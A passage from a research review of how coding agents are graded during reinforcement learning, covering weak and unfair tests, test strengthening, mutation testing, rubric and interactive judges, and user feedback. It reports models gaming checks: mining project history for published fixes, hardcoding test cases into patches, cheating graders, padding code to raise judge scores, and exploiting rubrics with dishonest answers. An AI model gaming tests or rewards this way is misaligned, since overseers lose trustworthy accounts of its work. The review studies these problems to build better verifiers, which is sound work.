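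A task from pandas shows what a model can learn from a test that is unfair but passable. The issue asks the developers to discourage users from passing JSON text directly to the function `read_json`, but doesn't specify the wording of a warning. The hidden test requires the project's exact wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the official sentence and passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. Since pandas is public and popular, the model may have seen the official sentence in its earlier training, in which case GRPO was rewarding it for remembering that sentence.

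An unfair test can also reward work that nobody requested. In one issue from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the request is to split one list into pages, but the hidden tests also require this for a second list. Of 40 training attempts, 30 made the requested change and failed only the test of the second list. The only attempt that passed had changed both lists, though a user who wants small, focused changes would prefer the 30 that failed.

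The audited set also gave the model more opportunities to learn, because its never-solved tasks were solvable and the model began to solve some of them. These tasks supplied 6.9% of the groups with both outcomes, compared with 2.6% for the original set's never-solved tasks. The experiment can't separate the benefit of these extra opportunities from the benefit of removing misleading ones. But having more groups with both outcomes isn't enough by itself to produce a larger gain, since the filtered set had the most of any set and gained no more than the original.

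### New tests against false positives

The same experiment found no clear benefit from catching wrong patches. Zhang, Xu and colleagues wrote scripts that exposed wrong patches and turned these scripts into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 audited tasks. In a sample of passing patches from training, the new tests caught 25% of the false positives. About half of the false positives were on tasks without new tests.

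Adding the tests lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by 0.1 points and raised the SWE-bench Pro score by 1.1. The gain on Pro depends on a single run that scored 61.6%, while the other two scored 55.6% and 54.9%. Three runs are too few to rule out an effect, but these results aren't good evidence of one.

A further check suggests that the new tests barely changed the model's behavior. On the 143 tasks, the training reward was about 13 points lower with the new tests than without them, but stricter tests would fail more patches even if the model wrote exactly the same code. The researchers therefore applied the new tests to patches from two runs that had trained without them, and the reward fell by about as much. Models trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than models trained without them.

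Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect. They took the tasks where their auditing agent had got a wrong patch past the tests and asked an agent based on the same model to strengthen those tests. They gave it the issue, the reference fix, copies of the test files and a command line in the task's environment. Every new check had to follow from the issue or the project's established public behaviour, and the agent must not test private functions or the wording of the reference fix. The new tests had to fail on the original code and pass on the reference fix.

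The agent strengthened the tests of 4,909 out of 5,351 tasks, adding about four graded tests per task on average. On some tasks, it tightened an existing check instead. One old test used `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which accepts any non-empty list, though it looks as if it requires a list with one entry. Python treats the `1` as an error message. The agent replaced the check with a comparison against the list's exact contents.

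In another task, the program doccmd runs commands on code examples in documentation files, and users can choose which file types it reads. A patch that always looked for two fixed file types passed the old tests but failed when the agent added a test with a different file type. But the researchers introduced a systematic check of this kind only after training, and ran it on 20 tasks. For most of the strengthened tasks, nobody confirmed that a particular wrong patch passed the old tests and failed the new ones.

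They then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. The copy trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of their SWE-bench Verified tasks after 200 updates. The other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 updates and trailed at every point of comparison.

On the training tasks, however, the model with the old tests appeared to do better. A task was set aside as mastered once all eight attempts in a group had passed. After 250 updates, the model with the old tests had mastered 40.9% of its tasks and the model with the new tests 29.0%. Some of the apparent mastery under the old tests must have come from wrong patches that passed. The gap doesn't show exactly how much, because the two models had also learned different things by then.

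The main weakness is that most of the comparisons by Liu and colleagues use a single seed, as they state. In the other experiment, runs on the same original tasks differed by up to 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, so a gap of 3.6 points could be partly luck. A lead at every point of comparison adds only a little evidence, because a run that gets ahead early will often stay ahead.

### Short programming problems

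A third experiment had more runs, but much smaller models and simpler tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. Another project, MBPP+, offers about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, using either the original tests or the MBPP+ tests to compute the reward, with five seeds for each and 400 updates per run. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing the most striking result afterwards.

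The models trained with the extra tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out problems. The statistical upper bound on their advantage was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a negligible difference. Results for two other models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, were within the same limit.

This experiment also used the extra tests to grade solutions to the held-out problems, so a model would have scored higher if it wrote fewer of the wrong programs that the original tests accept. The comparison favoured the models trained with the extra tests, but they still gained almost nothing.

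The original tests rewarded wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests during the main model's training but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Some of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty, so the stricter reward also had errors. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but made no detectable difference to ability.

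Wrong passes did not become more common as training went on, even when it was extended to twice as many updates. In the main model, their share was already at its usual level in the first few updates, and the untrained models had produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training rewarded mistakes the models were already making and did not teach them to look for weaknesses in the tests.

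### When wrong passes multiply

On SWE-Gym, the share of wrong passes also stayed much the same throughout training, with the new tests written by Zhang, Xu and colleagues rejecting about 19% of the passing patches on the affected tasks.

Deliberate shortcuts can behave very differently. Liu and colleagues report a training run in which the project copies still contained later versions, including the correct fixes. The share of attempts that looked into that later history rose from about 5% after 10 updates to 99% by update 200.

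The likely reason is that the same command works in any project, just as the word "python" worked on every arithmetic problem. By contrast, a patch that doesn't handle `2h` passes only the tests for `parse_duration`, and a patch that ignores an option in pandas passes only the tests for that function. Rewarding unrelated oversights doesn't give the model a simple rule to learn. It may still teach the model a vague habit, such as stopping once the reported case works, but none of these experiments measures that directly.

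### Why the results on false positives differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results need not contradict each other.

| | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Chuyifei Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | repository issues | repository issues | short Python problems |
| Tasks with changed tests | 143 of 512 | nearly all of 4,889 | all 250 |
| Model size, in billions of parameters | 9 | 4 | 1 to 1.5 |
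| Updates per run | 80 | at least 250 | 400 |
| Runs per set of tests | 3 | apparently 1 | 5 for the main model |
| Tests that grade the held-out tasks | the benchmarks' own | the benchmark's own | the extra tests |
| Effect of stricter tests, in points | −0.1 and +1.1 | about +3.6 | +0.2 |

The most important difference between the two experiments on repository issues is probably how many tasks had their tests changed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues changed the tests of just over a quarter of their tasks, and most of the false positives still passed. Liu and colleagues used only tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong patch. Their audit found such weak tests on 30.0% of tasks, so an ordinary collection would contain tasks both with and without them. Developers who strengthen the tests of a whole collection should therefore expect a smaller gain than 3.6 points.

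The new tests in the two experiments also check for different mistakes. The scripts in the SWE-Gym experiment detect damage to behaviour that worked before. The strengthened tests in the other experiment mostly check whether a patch fully does what the issue asks, which is also what SWE-bench Verified mainly measures, because its tests come from the pull request that resolved the issue. Learning to avoid breaking distant code might therefore not raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, even though learning to resolve issues fully could.

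Part of the harm in Liu and colleagues' runs may have come from losing useful tasks rather than from learning bad habits. Their rule permanently drops a task from training once all eight attempts pass its tests, so a task with weak tests can be dropped even if half of the patches are wrong. By update 250, the rule had dropped about 580 more tasks with the old tests than with the new ones. The runs on SWE-Gym never dropped tasks, so weak tests couldn't do this kind of harm there.

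The MBPP result is the most statistically reliable of the three, but it is the furthest from how current coding agents are trained. MBPP problems are short, and a function of a few lines has fewer places for an unnoticed mistake. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may also fail mostly because it can't solve the problem at all.

Grading by tests can hide a real improvement. If a benchmark's own tests accept a patch that breaks something else, a model that stops writing such patches doesn't score any higher. This could explain the lack of an effect on SWE-Gym, although the model's small response to the new tests during training suggests there was little improvement to hide. It can't explain the gain Liu and colleagues found, because the same weakness in the benchmark would have made their gain look smaller.

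There is therefore stronger evidence that unfair tests harm training than that lax tests do. Three experiments found that removing tasks whose statements and tests don't match helped, and one of them used repeated runs and matched difficulty. The only clear effect of false positives on repository tasks apparently comes from a single pair of runs.

All of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how wrong patches affect supervised fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues found that a few deliberate hacks among the fine-tuning examples can have a large effect. A corresponding experiment for ordinary mistakes would remove the wrong patches that Rajan found in SWE-smith's 5,016 successful attempts and retrain the model.

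## What can repair, supplement or replace the tests?

If a wrong patch passes the tests, the obvious remedy is to write another test that it fails. A language model can write one in seconds, but the new test may be wrong. Researchers therefore keep it only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it.

### Adding tests

Rajan measured how often generated tests fail this check. He had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block wrong patches on a few SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed. He re-examined six faulty tests and traced each failure to a specific bug, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

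He also had a model judge whether each test would block its wrong patch. The judge answered yes 92 times, and running the code could settle 61 of these cases. The judge was right in only 31 of them. In 14 others the reference fix failed the test, and in 16 the wrong patch passed it. When the tests had not first been run on the reference fix, the judge counted seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Results from eight tasks and an older model can't establish a general error rate. But running a test doesn't take much compute, so there is little reason to rely on a model's opinion instead.

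Rajan's later pipeline runs every test. It produced a verified test for 290 of the 324 wrong patches he had by then confirmed in SWE-smith's attempts. For the other 34, no test met both conditions. New tests can also reject patches they were not written for. On eight DeepSWE tasks, tests written for 12 wrong patches rejected 31 of 437 passing patches, including those 12. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, so some may be correct.

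The rule can't prevent such unfair rejections, because it compares only two patches. For example, the version of `parse_duration` that cannot read `2h` raises a `ValueError` when given the text `soon`, but with Python's own message, which doesn't contain "invalid duration". A test that requires those words passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong patch, so the rule keeps it. The test still doesn't check `2h`, and it rejects correct solutions that word the message differently.

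When Zhang, Xu and colleagues added tests to SWE-Gym, they used a stricter rule that a new test also had to pass with every other passing patch their audit had not labelled a false positive. This keeps new tests from rejecting alternative solutions, but only those a model has already written. Current models struggle to write tests that are both strict and fair. Rajan cites a benchmark, SWEPatchTest, in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

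### Mutation testing and property-based testing

A test written in response to a wrong patch closes only a gap that somebody has already found. Mutation testing looks for other gaps by deliberately introducing errors into the code. A program makes one small change to a correct solution and runs the tests. If they all still pass, the changed version is called a surviving mutant, and a test may be missing.

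In `parse_duration`, changing 60 to 6 makes the test on `1h30m` fail, so the tests catch this mutant. Another mutant removes the final question mark from the pattern, which makes the minutes required. The function then rejects `2h`, but the tests on `45m`, `1h30m` and the error message all pass. A developer who looks at this mutant will see that no test covers hours on their own.

Some surviving mutants are harmless. Changing `hours or 0` to `hours or "0"` has no effect, because `int` turns both into zero. Mutation also alters only existing code, so if users wanted to enter days as well, the function would have no code for days to mutate.

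In property-based testing, a developer states a rule that should hold for all inputs of some kind, and a library such as Hypothesis generates inputs that might break it:

```python
@given(st.integers(0, 99), st.integers(0, 59))
def test_parts_add_up(h, m):
    total = parse_duration(f"{h}h") + parse_duration(f"{m}m")
    assert total == parse_duration(f"{h}h{m}m")
```

The faulty version crashes on the first pair of numbers because it can't read hours on their own, such as `2h`. Nobody had to work out the right answer for each input, which eases the oracle problem, but somebody still has to think of a useful rule. The ordinary tests remain necessary because a function that always returns 0 also satisfies the rule used here. A more obvious rule is that parsing the output of `format_duration` should return the original number. But if `format_duration` always writes the minutes, as in `1h0m`,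 a test of that rule would never try `2h` and would miss the mistake.

Rajan applied mutation to answers instead of code. He took the reference outputs of 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a scientific computing benchmark, and corrupted them with noise, wrong scaling or missing values. Of the 40 graders, 35 rejected every clearly wrong output whose error exceeded the intended tolerance. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted missing values in place of the answers. Models he had told to attack the graders had exploited none of these five weaknesses. Mutation and attacks by models evidently find different faults, and mutation needs no language model.

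### Training a model to write tests

An agent that misunderstands an issue can write a test with the same misunderstanding, and its wrong patch will then pass. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents. A test agent sees the issue and the original code and writes a test that must fail on that code. A repair agent then writes a patch and can revise it up to five times but can't change the test.

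The test agent was trained with reinforcement learning. A test's reward is 0 unless it fails on the original code and passes on the reference fix. If it does both, the reward is 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the test separates correct from incorrect patches among up to eight examples. The full training raised the share of tests that met both conditions from 22.2% to 62.2%.

The next table shows the effect on SWE-bench Verified. Both agents use the same model, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B.

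| Repair agent | Who wrote the tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | nobody | 61.2% |
| Untrained | the untrained test agent | 57.3% |
| Untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| Trained | nobody | 68.3% |
| Trained | the trained test agent | 72.6% |

Poor tests were worse than none, presumably because they led the repair agent to change patches that were already correct. Good tests helped, but the trained test agent accounts for only 4.3 of the 11.4 points gained. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that even the 4.3 points include the benefit of extra computation.

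*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses mutation as a training reward. The model writes a patch and a test for it, a program creates faulty variants of the patch, and the model gets a higher reward if its test detects them. On a fixed set of patches, the trained model's tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong ones, compared with 73.0% after fine-tuning alone, and also accepted more of the correct ones. However, only 41.7% of the patches the tests accepted were correct, which is better than the original model's 26.8% but too low for the tests to serve as the only grader.

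Both methods train models using the hidden tests that this kind of training was meant to improve on. Mohsin and colleagues count a variant as wrong only if it fails the hidden tests. The mutant of `parse_duration` that can't read `2h` passes those tests, so the model would get no reward for detecting it. A test writer might still apply what it learns from well-tested projects to poorly tested ones, but neither experiment measures this.

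### Adding the missing requirement

An unfair test needs a different repair. Developers can delete the check or tell the model what the check requires. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did the second, leaving the tests almost untouched and adding a list of requirements to the task statement. For `parse_duration`, the list might include the requirement that the error message contain "invalid duration".

They accepted a repair only if two models agreed that it did not give away the solution and the repaired task then passed the whole audit. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 succeeded. On the repaired tasks, their 9-billion-parameter model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. Its average did not change on unrepaired tasks that they measured again. This is good evidence that the missing information, rather than the difficulty, caused many of the failures.

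More than two thirds of the repair attempts failed, though, and those tasks had to be removed. A test that calls a private function, for instance, may be hard to explain without describing the solution. Repair also turns accidental details, such as the wording of a message, into official requirements. That does little harm if the model is learning to follow instructions, but it gives the model no practice at inferring what people leave unsaid. Whether repairing tasks trains a better model than removing them is still unknown, because the training experiment mostly tested removal.

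A simpler audit may be enough. Claude's verdicts from reading the tests, without running any code, matched the final verdicts on 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched on 95%. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the audit ran code only for checks that one of the models had flagged. Zhang, Xu and colleagues have not tested whether tasks chosen by a single reading would train an equally good model.

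### Repair by hand

People can repair both the tests and the task statements. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents a revised version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks, released after OpenAI's audit found about 30% of the original broken. Rajan reports that engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the original 731 tasks, about 50 minutes each. The new version also blocks agents' internet access, except for the connection to the model, and grades every patch in a fresh copy of the project. An agent can therefore no longer download the published fix or gain credit for changes outside its patch.

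The best agent solves 99.4% of the revised tasks, compared with a top score of 80.3% on the old version. Newer models may explain some of this rise, but a score this close to 100% would be hard to reach if many tests still rejected correct solutions.

Repaired tests can still accept wrong patches. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the repaired tasks, once without seeing the tests and once after reading them. It got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that blocked only the two arguments that the tests try. On 35 more tasks, a patch passed but Rajan couldn't determine whether it was correct. The model was told to cheat and could read the tests, so 23% is not the rate at which ordinary agents submit wrong patches. But the result shows that careful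 engineers can spend hundreds of hours on a benchmark and still leave many tests too weak.

Manual repair is also too slow for most training sets. The work on SWE-bench Pro averaged about 33 minutes for each of the 731 original tasks. At that rate, the 32,079 tasks of SWE-rebench V2 would take roughly 17,700 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one engineer.

### Models as judges

A model that reads a patch can detect things that tests can't, such as code copied from elsewhere in the project. In R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues used two verifiers to choose the best of several attempts at a task. One ran generated tests, and the other was a model trained to estimate from the record of an attempt whether it had succeeded. The tests often didn't distinguish between the candidates, and style biased the trained model's estimates. The chosen patches solved 42% to 43% of SWE-bench Verified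 with either verifier alone and 51% with both. The gain makes sense if the two verifiers make different mistakes.

For work without useful tests, researchers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. The Qwen Team used their web development checklists this way to grade pages from eight models. *The Verification Horizon* reports a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 between the judge's ranking of the models and people's ranking. But in about 15,700 comparisons between two individual pages, the judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, though ties may explain part of the disagreement. The low agreement matters for training because methods such as GRPO compare individual attempts, so the judge's errors don't cancel out as they can in a model's average score.

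Models often write the rubrics as well. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tests how easily an answer can exploit such a rubric. Its tasks are questions about documents, not programming. Each question calls for a firm conclusion that the documents don't support, and an honest answer has to say that. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no trials of prevention. A model wrote a rubric that gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. A dishonest answer scored 100 points and the honest one scored 36.

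Across 150 questions, attackers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. No attack succeeded on the 45 hardest questions when the rubrics were based on a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims, so the weakness comes from how models write rubrics, not from rubrics in general. The rates are uncertain because they depend on the model set-up that decides which answers are dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only that set-up and kept the same 45 rubrics and answers, the exploitation rate rose from 33.3% to 75.6% with one alternative and to 66.7% with another.

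A coding rubric could fail in the same way if its author misread the request. *RubricArmor* (2026) also describes poor answers that get full marks under generated rubrics, and proposes exposing these weaknesses while the rubric is being written.

### Using the program

A judge that only reads code and looks at screenshots can't tell whether a menu opens. When the Qwen Team used such judges as a reward, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code.

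The alternative in *The Verification Horizon* is to test the page by using it. A model first plans a list of actions, such as filling in a form and pressing a button. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens. Another model then grades the recording and the code against a checklist. For the time-sheet program, the plan might be to enter `2h` and check whether the weekly total changes. Models trained with this reward scored higher on held-out tasks than those trained with the static judges, and their code did not keep growing.

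The team also used the judge to filter examples for fine-tuning, keeping the best of four attempts. The score on a benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84. The published comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the judge. The planner also has to choose all its actions in advance, which saves money but means it can't react if the page does something unexpected.

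For programs written from scratch, the team had an agent inspect the code and write its own tests. On 104 such tasks, they checked how often the agent's top choice among up to four programs was also the best according to the original tests. Better instructions raised this from 57.9% to 67.4%. With earlier instructions, the agent had judged code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or made excuses for failures. Even more detailed instructions lowered the figure to 59.6%.

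### Learning from what users say

The person who made a request is usually the best judge of whether the result meets it. The Qwen Team had already labelled engineers' replies to a coding assistant as positive, neutral or negative. *The Verification Horizon* also describes how they trained on these labels. For each stretch of work $S$ that a user reacted to, they calculate

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\right],$$

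where $y_t$ is the $t$-th piece of text, $\pi_\theta$ gives its probability under the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the model before this training. The sum shows how much likelier the model has become to produce that work. Training raises it after positive replies and lowers it after negative ones. On neutral stretches, the model simply learns by imitation.

This scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for imitating everything, and 28.1% on an internal benchmark of software tasks, compared with 14.8%. The replies were therefore useful even for tasks graded by tests.

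A simpler method, deleting the work that users disliked, lowered the model's average over three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving that work slightly less weight than the rest raised the average to 44.4%. An attempt that ends in a complaint evidently still contains a lot of competent work, such as finding the right file.

Users can judge only what they notice. An engineer will complain if `2h` crashes the program, but may not notice a security hole or a slow report that causes trouble a year later. The method also needs many users who agree to share their work.

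### Training without unit tests

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, dispense with tests when they make training data. They tell a capable model, the teacher, that a randomly chosen function has a certain type of problem, and let it change the code. A model then describes the change in the style of a pull request. The teacher next receives only this description and the original code, and tries to make the change again. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the sets of changed lines in the two patches, the score is

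$$r = \frac{|P_1 \cap P_2|}{|P_1|}.$$

A score of 1 means that the second patch contains every changed line of the first. The researchers can use this score to select which of the teacher's attempts the student model learns to imitate.

The score is a poor measure of whether a patch works. A correct `parse_duration` written in a different style might share no lines with the first version, while a broken copy with 60 changed to 6 would share all but one. However, the method works on any project, including one with no tests, and the vague instructions often lead to refactoring or better documentation, which the entry rule for test-derived tasks excludes.

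In a comparison with SWE-smith, Qwen 3-32B was trained separately on two sets of 4,776 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model trained on Shen and colleagues' data, here limited to attempts with a score of 1, solved 30.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while the model trained on SWE-smith's test-checked data solved 25.3%. Both figures are averages over three runs, and the gap is well outside the usual variation. But SWE-smith's data had worked better with an older base model, at 32.6%, so the result may depend on which base model is used.

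They then varied the required score between 0 and 1, using up to 7,400 attempts, and found no significant difference. This gives some support to their claim that checking matters little at this scale, but with three runs per setting and a p-value of 0.066, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also compared degrees of overlap between patches, and no one ran tests to find out which patches worked. A direct test would train one student on attempts that pass a project's tests and another on attempts that fail them.

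The teacher's written reasoning mattered far more. When the researchers removed it from 4,200 attempts, leaving only the actions, the student's score fell from 41% to 23%. Together with the Qwen Team's result on disliked work, this suggests that a student learns mainly how to go about a task, which even a failed attempt can show.

The best model reached 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified, or 54.2% with a longer context window. Shen and colleagues estimate that overtaking earlier fully open models costs about $2,000 with their method. They also estimate that, for equal performance, it costs 26 times less than one reinforcement learning system and 57 times less than SWE-smith. These ratios rely on fitted curves, and part of the saving probably comes from a cheaper and more effective teacher model, so they don't measure the cost of the tests alone.

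Tests therefore seem unnecessary for teaching a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Reinforcement learning may still need them, because no teacher shows the model what to do and it learns only from the verdict on its attempts. The overlap score would make a poor reward because it doesn't penalise extra lines, so a model could raise it by adding code. Shen and colleagues expect that verification may become necessary once a model has learned what it can from unchecked attempts. They removed tests from the training data but still used SWE-bench Verified's unit tests to measure every result.

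### Does any fixed verifier suffice?

*The Verification Horizon* judges verifiers by three criteria. Scalability is whether a verifier can run as often as training requires. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent it captures. Robustness is whether its verdicts stay correct for unusual solutions and when a model is trained to satisfy it. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

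| Verifier | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project's own tests | high | low | medium |
| Tests added against known wrong patches | high | low to medium | medium |
| Tests from a trained test writer | high | low to medium | unknown |
| Tests and statements repaired by hand | low | medium | medium |
| Tests combined with a learned model | high | medium | unknown |
| Model with a generated rubric | high | medium | low |
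| Interactive judge, for web pages | medium | medium to high | medium |
| Users' replies | medium | high for what users notice | medium |
| Overlap between two patches | high | low | low as a reward |
| Expert review | low | high | high, though experts disagree |

No row is high in all three columns, which is consistent with the Qwen Team's assessment. Their main, stronger claim is that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier along with the model.

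Several results suggest this. Rajan's newer attacker got wrong patches past the same SWE-bench Verified tests on far more tasks than his older one did. The judges that read code and screenshots stopped being useful once models learned to write more code. Rebuilding graders can also help. In a project Rajan cites, one agent attacked Terminal-Bench's graders and another repaired them, which cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating from 69.9% to 12.1%.

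But a verifier doesn't fail just because it stays the same. In the experiments on short Python problems and on SWE-Gym, ordinary wrong passes did not become more common as training continued. When Rajan gave an agent up to an hour per task to fool the graders of Terminal-Bench-Science, the agent failed on all 61 tasks that finished. A fixed check can be enough when someone can state exactly what a right answer is, as in arithmetic, and the model can't tamper with the check. The claim is most convincing for requests whose intent nobody has fully written down.

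The Qwen Team also appeal to Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a given way. This rules out a perfect universal verifier, but a verifier doesn't have to decide every case. It could accept only programs that come with a proof of correctness and reject the rest. The theorem also assumes that the desired behaviour is already defined, and defining it is usually the harder part.

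Their experiments don't show that the monitor's list of shortcuts had to be updated during training. They compared a monitor that was updated throughout training with no monitor, but not with a monitor that kept its original list.
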